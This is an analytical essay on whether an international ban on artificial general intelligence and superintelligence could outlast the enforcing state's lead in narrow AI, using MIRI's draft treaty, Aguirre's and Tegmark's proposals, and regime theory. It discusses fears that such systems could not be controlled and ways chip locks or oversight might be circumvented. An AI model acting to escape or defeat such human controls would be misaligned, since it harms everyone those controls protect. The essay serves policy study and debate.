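# Could a ban on advanced AI outlast the technological lead of the state that enforces it?

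## What kind of AI ban is at issue, and what would its enforcer's lead consist of?

Since 2024 several researchers have proposed an international ban on general-purpose superhuman AI that would leave narrower AI tools legal. The ban would cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people do, and superintelligence, meaning one that far surpasses them. The researchers fear that nobody could control such a system, and that a single one, built anywhere, would endanger everyone. No such ban exists, so any conclusion about how one would fare is an inference from plans, theory and older treaties on other subjects.

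A ban needs an enforcer, the state or coalition that detects and punishes violations. The enforcer might have better narrow tools than everyone else, such as sharper image analysis for finding hidden data centres or stronger cyber weapons for switching them off. That advantage, measured in time or in performance, is the enforcer's lead. The lead may not last as long as the ban is supposed to. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) plan for a halt that could last decades in their full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

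### Where the proposals draw the line

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) gives the most explicit account of what would stay legal. He describes AGI as the overlap of three properties: autonomy (the system acts independently), generality (it works across many fields and adapts to new ones) and intelligence (it is very good at cognitive tasks). Any system that lacks at least one of these is "tool AI". Some tools have only one of the properties, such as an auction-bidding bot (autonomy) or AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go (intelligence). Systems with two, such as a self-driving car or a brilliant "oracle" that only answers questions, are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre would regulate them but not ban them.

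Such a ban would still allow a great deal, including much that a defence ministry would want. *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human on what to build instead of AGI, includes a national security programme with security mechanisms inside chips, mathematical proof that a system's off-switch works, and AI tools that rewrite existing software so that it is verifiably secure.

Aguirre admits that the line between permitted and banned systems is blurrier than the diagram of three circles suggests. Pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He also expects developers under a compute limit to spend perhaps half their budget on general training and half on a few specialities, which would produce systems with near-human general ability and superhuman skill in those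 specialities. An enforcer's tool for reading satellite images would clearly be narrow, but a tool for breaking into unfamiliar computer networks probably needs programming skill, planning and some freedom to act. One of the tools an enforcer would value most is therefore close to what it has banned.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, instead draws the line at whether people can control the AI. In *The Hopium Wars*, a 2024 essay, he defines tool AI as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals", and he counts today's military AI as tool AI because commanders do not want to lose control of their technology. In his strategy, the United States and China each first adopt national safety standards out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft. AGI fails those standards until somebody can show how to control it. Because both countries are then bound by their own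 rules, they have a reason to harmonise them and to take up "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world to follow suit". Meanwhile everybody goes "full steam ahead" with tools. If an enforcer relies on having better tools, a rival can therefore catch up with it without breaking any rules.

### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published their draft in November 2025. MIRI is a non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic. Aguirre starts from properties and Tegmark from control, but Scher and colleagues start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

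Scher and colleagues would prohibit any party from training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit code and data in advance and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would have no oversight. The upper limit is below the compute used for frontier models even in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art that August, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose the limit partly as a buffer, since better algorithms get more out of the same compute.

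The rules on chips make it possible to verify compliance with the limits. Within 120 days, each state must move every cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities, where inspectors, cameras and power readings show what the chips are doing. The threshold is sixteen because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for cheating.

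The draft also restricts research on better training methods for general systems, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, remains unrestricted, and a technical body can license even very large training runs for uses such as self-driving vehicles. The draft provides for revision and, as MIRI's *Summary* explains, for withdrawal on twelve months' notice.

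Aguirre's cap on training is 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's, so the two plans would leave an enforcer with quite different tools. Aguirre's would let states keep building large general models below the cap, with heavy legal liability for the dangerous ones. Under MIRI's, an enforcer would depend on existing models, small new ones and licensed specialist systems.

The MIRI draft puts an Executive Council in charge, which at first has two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus. A short-notice "challenge inspection" also requires consensus, so either member could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Against each other, the two would have their own intelligence services, which they are expected to use, and the right of any party to take "protective actions" that the Council reviews afterwards. None of these provisions assumes that one side has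 better tools. Scher and colleagues even list giving up America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, and they judged that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sketched a very different order in October 2024. Tegmark wrote his essay against it and quotes the central passage. In Amodei's scenario, a coalition of democracies secures its chip supply, scales up AI quickly and keeps chips from its adversaries. It uses the resulting advantage, "even just a temporary one", to gain military superiority. It also shares the benefits of AI with countries that support it, and more and more countries join. The remaining adversaries, by then isolated, are better off accepting the same bargain than competing with a stronger opponent. Amodei calls the hoped-for result an "eternal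 1991", after the year the Soviet Union fell. Daily Maverick (2024), a South African news outlet, also saw military strength as central to Amodei's essay, and called the idea "almost convincing".

This plan is not a ban, because the coalition would build the systems that Aguirre, Tegmark and MIRI want to prevent. *The Hopium Wars* criticizes it for this, arguing that if the West races, China will race too, both will cut corners, and AGI will arrive before anyone can control it. Whoever is right about that, Amodei's passage contains an idea that the ban proposals lack, which is that a short-lived advantage might secure a long-lived settlement. Adversaries would have two reasons to settle, since they would get a share of the benefits and avoid fighting a superior opponent. The second reason would last only as long as the coalition remained superior.

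None of the ban's proponents asks for a single dominant enforcer. Tegmark and MIRI want two great powers to act together. Aguirre also wants the United States and China to decide separately against superintelligence before they agree with others, and he notes that sovereign states could enforce the rules without a global body. He says of the alternative that the record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great". Aguirre's ban, enforced by a state with Amodei's kind of advantage, is therefore a hybrid. It is still worth examining because a joint American and Chinese enforcer would face much the same difficulty with any other state that was catching up.

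### What a lead in narrow tools would add

Enforcing a ban means detecting violations, denying violators what they need, and punishing those who go ahead anyway. The MIRI draft has provisions for all three but does not discuss what better narrow AI would contribute to them, so the estimates below are inferences from how its provisions work.

In ordinary times, better tools would probably help the enforcer most with detection. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 H100-class chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Better image analysis, or software that matches power use against customs and sales records, would help the enforcer find smaller sites. But a violator with equally good tools can learn what gives a site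 away and disguise it, so the enforcer's advantage depends on having better tools than the violator. Other sources of information depend much less on AI. Inspectors can walk through a building, and researchers can defect. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum. There are also fairly few people to watch, since Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000.

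Denying other states AI chips depends mainly on who controls chip production. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make them. The draft would use these bottlenecks to deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement by default, and even a member would need the Council's consensus to import the equipment. This leverage comes from industry, alliances and trade, so an enforcer could keep all of it after losing its lead in software. That leverage can still erode in other ways, and Scher and colleagues point to China's emerging domestic supply chain.

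Better AI would matter to denial only in the contest over the locks on chips. Aguirre wants chips that report their location and stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their licence. These locks would have to withstand attack by a capable state, and Scher and colleagues expect current technology to have holes that a chip's owner could exploit. If enforcement relied on these locks, an enforcer that fell behind in cyber attack and defence could lose control of chips it had already let others have.

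Under the draft, punishment begins with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. If those fail, a state may sabotage a project by cyber attack, seize chips or destroy a facility by military force. Scher and colleagues cite Iran as precedent for both cyber sabotage and military strikes. Stuxnet, the computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, wrecked uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the two countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A lead in cyber tools would make sabotage possible more often, and so make punishment easier to carry out and to threaten, but a state without that lead could still use bombers and trade sanctions.

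Nuclear forces do not depend on an AI lead either. They protect the enforcer from retaliation, but they also protect a nuclear-armed violator from the enforcer. Even when its lead was greatest, the enforcer would find it hard to credibly threaten such a state with the heaviest punishments.

So losing the lead would not end enforcement. If the enforcer lost only its advantage in narrow AI tools, it would find small hidden sites harder to detect and cyber sabotage less reliable, but its control of the chip supply and its power to impose sanctions could remain much the same. How much enforcement weakened would depend on how heavily it had relied on AI.

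### Regimes, hegemons and two separate questions

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether rules between states can survive the power that set them up, and their vocabulary fits the AI case reasonably well. In *Structural causes and regime consequences* (1982), Stephen Krasner defined a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge on a given issue. The MIRI draft, if states adopted it, would supply all four. Its principle is that superintelligence anywhere threatens everyone, and its norm is that no state builds it or lets others do so on its territory. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is a rule, and the Council's consensus voting is a decision-making procedure. But a text cannot make expectations converge, and a signed treaty that every party expected the others to break would hardly be a regime in Krasner's sense.

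A hegemon is a state strong enough to make and enforce the main rules among states on an issue. Amodei's coalition would come close to being one while its members held together. The joint enforcer that Tegmark and MIRI have in mind could act as a hegemon towards smaller states, but not between its own two halves. Keohane's *The demand for international regimes* (1982) starts from the puzzle of why regimes exist at all if, as the Realist school of international relations holds, power and conflict settle most things between states.

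Whether an AI ban could outlast its enforcer's lead involves two questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether states would still prefer to comply once nobody could force them to. They might, if they had come to share the fear of superintelligence, or if they valued the inspections that stopped their rivals from cheating. The second is what happens earlier, while the enforcer still leads but everyone can see its lead shrinking. A government may comply for now and plan to leave later. It may also use the time to build up permitted chips and tools that would let it develop the banned technology faster once it left. The enforcer can see the same trend, and has to decide what to do about such a government while it still has the lead.

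## Why might rules outlive the power that set them up?

After the Second World War, the United States led the other capitalist countries in writing rules for trade, money and oil. By the 1970s its economic dominance seemed to be fading, and scholars were asking whether states would go on obeying those rules once nobody could force them to. Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, recalls that Keohane had compared post-war America to Gulliver among the Lilliputians, and that Gulliver by then appeared to be shrinking. The debate that followed is probably the best available guide to how an AI ban might fare once its enforcer had lost its lead.

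### One stabiliser

The pessimists held what became known as hegemonic stability theory, the claim that cooperation among states depends on one dominant power and weakens when that power declines. Charles Kindleberger based his version on the world depression of the 1930s. He treated a stable world economy as a public good, which benefits every country whether or not it contributes. Each country would rather let others contribute, so countries provide too little of it unless one is big enough to gain by providing it alone. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) quotes his conclusion that the world economy needs "a stabilizer—one stabilizer".

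If its supporters are right about the danger, an AI ban would also be a public good, because states that never paid for inspectors or confronted violators would be as safe from superintelligence as the states that did.

Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, explained why a dominant state would want to set up an open trading system. He assumed that states care about income, growth, political power and social stability, and asked how open trade affects each. A state much larger and more advanced than its partners gains income from open trade. It suffers little social upheaval, because trade is a small part of its economy and its skilled workers can change jobs fairly easily. It also gains power, because it can threaten to close its borders, which would hurt its partners more than itself. To get other states to open their markets, it can offer access to its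 own, withhold grants, or undercut them in third countries. Krasner thought force was an inefficient way to change another country's economic policy.

Krasner argues that openness helps a large state's growth only while the state keeps its technological edge, because in the long run openness also gives competitors the knowledge to build up their own industries. So a declining hegemon may lose some of its reasons for upholding the rules along with some of its means. Whether the enforcer of an AI ban would lose its reasons would depend largely on why it wanted the ban. A government that feared superintelligence would still fear it after losing its lead, while one that had mainly wanted to protect its own advantage would have less reason to keep enforcing the ban.

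Robert Gilpin was more pessimistic about the same history. As Stone and colleagues summarise him, dominant powers build international institutions that reflect their own interests. If so, a rising state would have good reason to rewrite the rules as soon as it could.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, pointed out that the theory had two strands, which he called benevolent and coercive. A benevolent hegemon provides something that others want, while a coercive one makes others contribute. When a benevolent hegemon weakens, the other states have to decide whether to contribute to something they used to get free, whereas the weakening of a coercive hegemon lets states leave an arrangement they never wanted. An AI ban would probably include some states that were glad of the protection and others that complied only because they feared sanctions or sabotage.

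The record fits the theory only roughly. In one of the theory's founding texts, Krasner found that European tariffs fell from the 1820s to 1879, rose until the 1930s, and fell again after 1945. But he had to amend the theory because Britain and the United States both failed to change their trade policies when their interests as states changed. Domestic groups that had grown stronger under the old policies blocked the change. A long-lived AI ban might also create groups that would defend it, such as inspectorates, or companies that sell licensed specialist systems and do not want general ones as competitors.

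Later tests on trade gave mixed results, and in 2008 Stone and colleagues described the theory as "rather thoroughly discredited". The optimists could still be wrong, because cooperation without a hegemon might be possible but fragile.

### Keohane's case for persistence

The main reply was Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984). He agreed that American dominance had been important, perhaps crucial, in creating the post-war economic regimes. But he argued that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, so a regime can survive in conditions where it could not have been started. He argued this from the Realists' own assumption that governments are selfish and rational.

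Keohane began by asking why selfish governments would fail to make a deal that benefits all of them. Suppose that soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would spend $20,000 to dry its washing indoors. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can offer it $15,000 to stop, which leaves both better off. The economist Ronald Coase showed that bargaining can solve such problems if legal rights are settled, everyone has full information and bargaining costs nothing. World politics meets none of these conditions. Keohane argued that regimes exist because they partly make up for the lack of these conditions, and that they can keep doing so after the hegemon has weakened.

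He thought information was the most important thing regimes provide. His example is the market for used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one offer a low price for both, so the owners of sound cars refuse to sell. Similarly, a government that cannot judge whether another will keep its word will discount the other's promises or refuse the deal. A regime sets standards for judging governments' conduct, and its secretariat can give all members the same facts. The regime also brings officials into regular contact, sometimes so close that they see one another's confidential papers.

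Under an AI ban, the inspectors, cameras and chip declarations in MIRI's draft treaty would give members a view into each other's data centres. A member that left would probably lose that view, so it would have a reason to stay even if nobody could punish it for leaving. The reason would be stronger if it thought its rivals were close to a breakthrough.

Regimes also change what economists call transaction costs, the time, effort and money it takes to make agreements. Members already have a place to meet and agreed rules, so they need not start from nothing each time a problem comes up. Regimes also make improper deals riskier. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade treaty, a government that favoured one partner over another broke the rules, which gave others grounds to retaliate.

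Sunk costs also help regimes last. Governments cannot recover the effort they spent building a regime, and a rational government ignores that past effort when deciding whether to keep it. But the existing regime is still useful, so a new arrangement has to be enough better to justify discarding the old one. Keohane concludes that a regime can persist even when all its members would prefer somewhat different rules. He adds that if regimes took no effort to build, there would be little point in having them, since governments could make a new agreement whenever they needed one.

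To show how this could lead to lasting cooperation, Keohane borrowed a model that Oliver Williamson published in 1965 about oligopolies, markets with only a few sellers. Firms that communicate more tend to cooperate more, and a record of cooperation makes further cooperation easier. The group therefore tends to settle at either a high or a low level of communication and cooperation. A group at the low level moves to the high one only if conditions improve a great deal, and it then stays there unless they worsen a great deal.

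Suppose we score how favorable conditions are for cooperation from 0 to 100. A group starts to cooperate only when the score reaches 70, but then continues until the score falls below 40. A hegemon raises the score to 75, and cooperation begins. When the hegemon weakens and the score drops to 55, the group keeps cooperating, although a group that had never cooperated could not start at 55. If the score falls to 35, cooperation collapses, and a return to 55 will not restore it.

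If an AI ban worked like this, its enforcer would need to stay ahead only until the inspections were running and states had got used to relying on them. A ban still half built when the lead disappeared would never have reached the high level. If the model is right, any collapse would be sudden, so good compliance early in the enforcer's decline would be poor evidence of good compliance later.

Two of Keohane's mechanisms concern what a violator loses elsewhere. One is linkage between issues. He imagines a government whose manufacturers want protection from imported nuts and bolts. Protection may be in the government's interest on that issue alone, but other countries may respond by closing their markets to the semiconductors it wants to export. Keohane admits that if a regime stood entirely alone, a selfish government would stop complying once it had a better option. An AI ban would therefore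 be safer if breaking it put a state's trade, or its supply of chips, at risk. But retaliation also hurts the states that carry it out. When Keohane wrote, GATT members had used the treaty's provisions for retaliation only once, and to little effect.

Reputation can also lead governments to keep to the rules. A government that breaks its word finds it harder to get good terms in later agreements. The harm falls on that government alone, and nobody has to organise a punishment. This works only if the government expects to need more agreements and others can see what it is doing. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, quotes L. G. Telser, who studied self-enforcing agreements, which each party prefers to keep even without outside compulsion. Telser wrote that a stock of goodwill is itself a temptation to cheat, because its owner can profit by using it up. The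 prospect of losing future gains, rather than the goodwill already built up, deters cheating.

Telser's point is a problem for an AI ban because a government that expected superintelligence to put it permanently ahead might also expect never to need anyone's trust again. Concern for reputation would therefore do least to deter the most serious violation. This objection applies less to Keohane's other mechanisms, but he developed them for economic relations, and violations may do more harm in security matters.

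He expected a long lag between American decline and any breakdown of the post-war regimes, because they were unusually dense, with officials in constant contact. That is a reason to expect a regime to last for some time after its hegemon has weakened, but not indefinitely. People sometimes attribute a stronger claim to him.

### Money, trade and oil

Under the Bretton Woods system, agreed in 1944, most countries fixed the value of their currencies against the dollar, and the United States promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold. The American government kept to these rules for some years after they had become inconvenient, then broke them unilaterally on 15 August 1971. The fixed exchange rates soon disappeared, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the organisation at the centre of the system, survived.

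Whether the monetary regime survived depends on what counts as the regime. Russett (1985), in *The mysterious case of vanishing hegemony; or, Is Mark Twain really dead?*, cites two economists, Hugh Patrick and Henry Rosovsky, who saw floating exchange rates as a way to preserve the liberal economic order. On their view, the principle of a liberal order outlived the rule of fixed exchange rates. An AI ban could survive in a similar way if its members replaced one compute limit with another and still agreed that nobody should build superintelligence. But the hegemon itself broke the monetary rules, so a ban's members would have to worry about the enforcer's compliance as well as everyone else's.

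Trade is Keohane's strongest example. He accepted that the trade regime had weakened in the 1970s, with more protection for textiles, steel and other threatened industries in both America and Europe. Yet the volume of industrialised countries' exports fell only in the severe recessions of 1975 and 1982–83, and in every other year it grew faster than their economies. Russett quotes Keohane's judgement that the regime had eroded substantially, but that trade wars had not broken out and governments had kept trying to cooperate.

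Keohane also noted that under the new protectionism the United States mostly avoided import quotas, which would have broken GATT rules. Instead it persuaded exporting countries to limit their sales "voluntarily". This took long negotiations, brought in less money than quotas would have, and often left loopholes through which imports kept growing. Governments evidently cared enough about the rules to accept these drawbacks rather than break them.

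An AI ban might erode in the same way. States could train many specialist systems just inside the licensing rules, or call a fairly general system a narrow tool. The trade regime remained useful despite a good deal of such evasion, because a world with some protection still gets most of the benefits of trade. A ban has much less room for evasion if, as its proponents believe, one superintelligence anywhere is enough for disaster.

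Oil is the hardest of the three cases for Keohane. Gottlieb uses it as a counterexample in *Post-Hegemonic Regimes and the Prospects for International Cooperation*, tracing a Western oil regime that began under American hegemony and collapsed after the United States lost relative power over petroleum. In Gottlieb's account, every Western attempt to build a workable replacement against OPEC, the exporters' cartel, failed.

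The main replacement was the International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries set up in 1974 after the first oil crisis. Its members agreed to share oil in an emergency by a formula fixed in advance. Keohane cites the IEA as evidence that a sudden crisis can produce a regime without a hegemon. But he also reports a study of its energy research programme, which found that commercial interests and national rivalries seemed to have blocked extensive cooperation.

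The IEA did not prevent a scramble for oil when the Iranian Revolution disrupted supplies. According to Alm (1981), the Iranian cutbacks of 1979 raised prices by 120 per cent in a year, and governments made so many special deals with one another that he doubted whether the sharing agreement would work. *Political Economy of World Energy* attributes part of the rise to panic among buyers, who drove the price up to $40 a barrel. Iraq attacked Iran in 1980, but by 1981 there was a surplus of oil. High prices had cut demand and encouraged substitutes, and oil was available from outside OPEC, so the calmer second crisis does not show much about the IEA either way.

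The three cases give Keohane uneven support. In trade, an existing regime weakened but held. In money, the organisation outlasted its central rule. In oil, the old regime collapsed and states built a new one, whose emergency plan looked doubtful in its first serious test. Colgan, Keohane and Van de Graaf (2011) later described a similar pattern in an article on energy. States can build robust regimes, such as the one around GATT, where power is concentrated and interests do not clash badly. Where power and interests are more fragmented, they often end up with a "regime complex", a loose collection of overlapping institutions.

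### Had American hegemony really ended?

Keohane's evidence tests his claim only if the United States had stopped being a hegemon, which Russett doubted. He distinguished a state's power base (its resources) from its control over outcomes, and argued that American control had not declined substantially, especially if one counts security as well as economics. He attributed much of this continuity to the kind of benefits the post-war order provided. Many of them went particularly to the United States, and the worldwide influence of American culture helped it keep control. Susan Strange had argued in 1982 that America was still an extraordinary power, and in the title of a 1987 article she called its lost hegemony a "persistent myth". If she and Russett were right, GATT may have lasted because the United States was still a hegemon.

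Keohane was writing about a narrower kind of hegemony, dominance of the world economy, which he judged by control over raw materials, capital, markets and the production of highly valued goods. The United States was less dominant in these areas than it had been in the 1950s. It had also become less willing to define its interests in ways that suited Europe and Japan, which had become less willing to defer to it. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) recalled arguing three decades earlier that America had lost its hegemony and that cooperation could persist without it.

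Russett granted that American decline looks more plausible when one looks at particular issues, and the clearest of these is oil. *Oil and Order (2021)* treats the changes in oil as a partial decline in American hegemony that has lessons for international order in general. But oil is also where the old regime did worst, which counts against Keohane's argument. In trade, where the regime held up best, the hegemon had lost the least, or at least still had a very large market and the military power that protected its main partners. The evidence that a regime can survive a partial decline is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can survive a complete one.

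The state enforcing an AI ban may be more likely to decline partially than completely. If it lost its advantage in cyber tools and image analysis but kept its influence over chip production, its position would roughly match that of the United States in 1975. If other countries were also making their own advanced chips, GATT's record would give much less reason to expect the ban to last.

### Sharing the job among a few states

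Snidal argued that both strands of hegemonic stability theory assume that states cannot act collectively, and that this assumption is probably wrong. His objection does not depend on how far America had declined. A few large states can together do what one hegemon did. In his simple formal models, a hegemon's decline may lead to a better overall result than its peak did, with a fairer distribution. The next-largest states have little reason to contribute while the hegemon provides everything. Once it no longer can, the outcome may depend on their contributions.

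This example uses invented numbers to show how this could work for an AI ban. Suppose enforcement costs 30 a year, the states that pay split the cost equally, and each large state values an enforced ban at 12.

| States sharing the cost | Each pays | Each gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | −18 |
| 2 | 15 | −3 |
| 3 | 10 | +2 |
| 4 | 7.5 | +4.5 |

One state would lose 18 by enforcing the ban alone, and two would lose 3 each. Three would gain 2 each, so three is the smallest group willing to enforce it.

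A group of three is also fairly stable in this example. If one member stopped paying, the other two would lose money and presumably stop as well, so the member that left would lose its gain of 2 and get nothing in return. The incentives are worse with four members, because if one leaves, the other three still gain by carrying on, and the state that left gets the full 12 without paying. A larger group therefore gains more in theory but is more exposed to free-riding.

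The result also depends on the numbers. If the enforcers lost their lead in narrow tools and detection became harder, the cost might rise from 30 to 40. Three states sharing it would then lose about 1.3 each, so they would need a fourth. But if two governments each valued the ban at 16, they could cover the original cost of 30 between them. Scher and colleagues think the stakes are far higher, and a government that agreed might be willing to pay the whole cost itself.

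The example leaves out several difficulties. It assumes that each member wants the ban enforced against itself as well as against outsiders, and that members will split the cost equally, though in practice each has a reason to claim it can afford less. Gowa, who thought the theory's critics had overstated their case, pointed to two more obstacles: each state's best choice depends on what the others do, and some states know things that others do not. In her view, the older theory accounted for these obstacles, even though it neglected the politics of trade between states with no government above them.

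Keohane would answer that regimes exist to reduce these problems. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* combines the two ideas, arguing that several great powers may together have a hegemon's resources and worldwide interests, but can act as a "group hegemon" only if they have a suitable institution to work through. For an AI ban, this would mean setting up the joint institution before it was needed to replace a single enforcer.

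Stone and colleagues later studied the same problem with a more general model, an endlessly repeated game. In each round, the leading state chooses a coalition and a level of contribution, and the others decide how much to give. In the model, institutions are an investment that speeds up the game by helping members notice cheating and respond to it sooner. A very strong leader usually ends up with a small coalition whose members contribute a lot and build institutions, while under a weaker leader more states take part but each contributes less.

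A ban whose enforcer is declining could gain members and still become easier to evade, if the wider coalition agreed only on occasional reports and a generous compute limit. The MIRI draft sets much stricter terms, including on-site inspectors and the registration of fairly small clusters of chips.

### When the hegemon walks out

Much better data now exist on the related question of what happens to institutions that a hegemon abandons. In *After Exit*, Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) collected 115 cases between 1945 and 2020 in which the United States withdrew from a multilateral institution, cut off all its funding, or refused to ratify an agreement it had signed. He compared up to ten years before each withdrawal with up to ten years after. He counted an institution as resilient if other states maintained their membership, their commitment to its rules or budget, and their regular meetings, and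 as decaying if any of these declined.

About 65 per cent of the institutions were resilient, and the proportion was similar during and after the Cold War. Organisations were resilient more often than bare agreements, at 80 per cent compared with 55 per cent.

Heinkelmann-Wild then used a statistical model to find which features were associated with survival. Institutionalisation, which he measured with an index of features such as precise rules, an independent secretariat, monitoring and enforcement, had the largest effect. A one-unit rise on the index increased the estimated probability of survival by about 38 percentage points. Institutions concerned with human rights, which he took as a sign of legitimacy, were about 28 points more likely to survive. Each other powerful member added about 2.5 points, and going from the fewest such members in the data to the most raised the probability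 by about 62 points.

This fits Keohane and Snidal quite well, since strong institutions and alternative leaders both seem to help institutions survive. But it is indirect evidence about decline, because a hegemon that withdraws may be as powerful as ever, while a declining one may stay and lose its influence over the other members. The measure is also fairly lenient, because an institution can keep its members and hold meetings without achieving much.

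One finding is less encouraging for an AI ban. Institutions were about 29 percentage points less likely to survive if cooperation without the United States was of little use, or if the United States worked against them from outside. Heinkelmann-Wild cites nuclear weapons and carbon emissions as things that can make a hegemon indispensable to solving a problem. After the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal, for example, it put pressure on the countries that remained, and Iran stopped complying. Heinkelmann-Wild judged each case from press coverage, think-tank reports and academic studies, so an institution's later failure may sometimes have made the hegemon look more important than it was.

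A state able to enforce an AI ban would very likely also be one of the states best able to build the banned AI. If it left, the other members could replace its money and perhaps its inspectors, but they would still have to stop it from building superintelligence. If it stayed but grew weaker, they would not have that problem, and the higher survival rates in Heinkelmann-Wild's data would be a more reasonable guide to whether the ban would last.

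## Would states still gain from an AI ban that nobody could force on them?

Keohane developed his argument from trade, money and oil, where a government that breaks a rule usually reduces its partners' exports or raises the prices they pay. A government that broke an AI ban might gain a decisive advantage over every other state, or lose control of what it had built. His reasons for expecting regimes to last may therefore apply only partly to a ban whose enforcer can no longer make other states comply.

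### Where Keohane's argument stops

Keohane relied on links between issues to keep governments to the rules, since a government that breaks one agreement can lose others. An AI ban would need to put much more at risk than a trade rule does. Earlier in 2026 the United States and China agreed on a framework for tariff cuts covering $30 billion of trade and extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Losing deals of that size would hardly stop a government that expected superintelligence to transform its economy and armed forces, but losing all its trade or its chip supply might.

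Reputation works only when others can see what a government is doing. Keohane adds in a footnote, citing Heymann, that they must also still be able to retaliate effectively. An enforcer that lost its lead might find it harder to do either.

He also noted that governments cooperate more easily where force is of little use, because then no sudden violent act can end their relationship. Superintelligence could end it in much the same way as such an act.

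Some of his other points are more favourable to an AI ban than to a trade regime. He thought countries would retaliate only weakly when a violation did little harm to any one of them, as with most trade quotas. If superintelligence endangers everyone, each state has a strong reason of its own to respond to a violator, provided it finds out in time. He also called the fear of setting a bad precedent "a weak reed", because a government weighs its own gain against its own loss and ignores the harm to others. Under an AI ban, a bad precedent could badly harm the government that set it, since its rivals might start building too and their systems would endanger it as well.

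Uncertainty about the future might also help states agree to a ban. Governments join regimes without knowing exactly how the rules will affect them later. Keohane compared this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules before they know their own place in society. A government that is unsure whether it would win a race to superintelligence has more reason to accept a ban than one that is confident of winning. A shrinking lead would make the leader less confident, but it would also give the states behind it more hope of winning.

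### Why security regimes are rarer

Robert Jervis asked in *Security Regimes* (1982) why states had built so few regimes for military matters. He thought that rivalry was sharper there than in economics, and that a state arming to defend itself looks much like one arming to attack. Mistakes are also more dangerous, and governments find it hard to tell what others are doing or how safe they already are. In his view, a security regime could form only if the great powers wanted one and each believed that the others valued it too. Each also had to believe that expansion was not the best route to safety, and that war and seeking security alone would hurt it. His best example was the Concert of Europe, in which the powers that had defeated Napoleon restrained their rivalry. It worked well from 1815 to 1823, and in a weaker form until the Crimean War.

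His condition about expansion has a close counterpart for AI. If a major power believed that getting superintelligence first would make it safest, a ban could hardly form, or last without an enforcer. States would also find it hard to judge each other's motives, because the same chips can train a licensed specialist system or a banned general one.

Charles Lipson argued in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984) that security cooperation differs from economic cooperation mainly in how much a state can lose, and how quickly, if its partner cheats. A country whose partner raises tariffs can raise its own the next year, having lost some sales in the meantime, but a country whose partner secretly builds a decisive weapon may never get the chance to respond. Poor monitoring is therefore much more dangerous in security than in trade.

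How far this applies to AI depends on how long a violation would take. On the MIRI draft's figures, a hidden site with 1,000 H100 chips would need about twelve days to reach the deliberately low limit of 10^24 FLOP. The same chips would need about 32 years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP. A site with 100,000 chips could reach that cap in about four months, but it would be hard to hide.

If superintelligence needs a very large training run, the other members would probably have some warning, and their position would be less desperate than Lipson's argument suggests. But nobody knows how much compute it needs, and better algorithms would reduce the amount.

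### Gaining less than a rival

Even a ban that left every state better off might fail if some states gained more than others. Keohane mentioned this possibility briefly: governments may want "positional goods" such as high status, and resist a deal that helps others more than themselves. Joseph Grieco made it the centre of his criticism of Keohane's school in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). He argued that states worry about their partners' gains because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He expressed this in a formula:

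U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is what a state gains from a deal, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state minds a gap between the two gains. U is how attractive the deal is to the state after accounting for that gap. Grieco expected k to be small between long-standing allies and large between rivals.

Suppose an AI ban brings a gain of 30 to its enforcer, which has the best narrow tools, and a gain of 20 to a rival with poorer ones. The rival's k is the weight it gives to the gap of 10 between those gains. If k is 0.5, the rival values the ban at 20 − 0.5 × 10, or 15. If k is 2, it values the ban at 20 − 2 × 10, or zero, even though it is 20 better off with the ban than without one.

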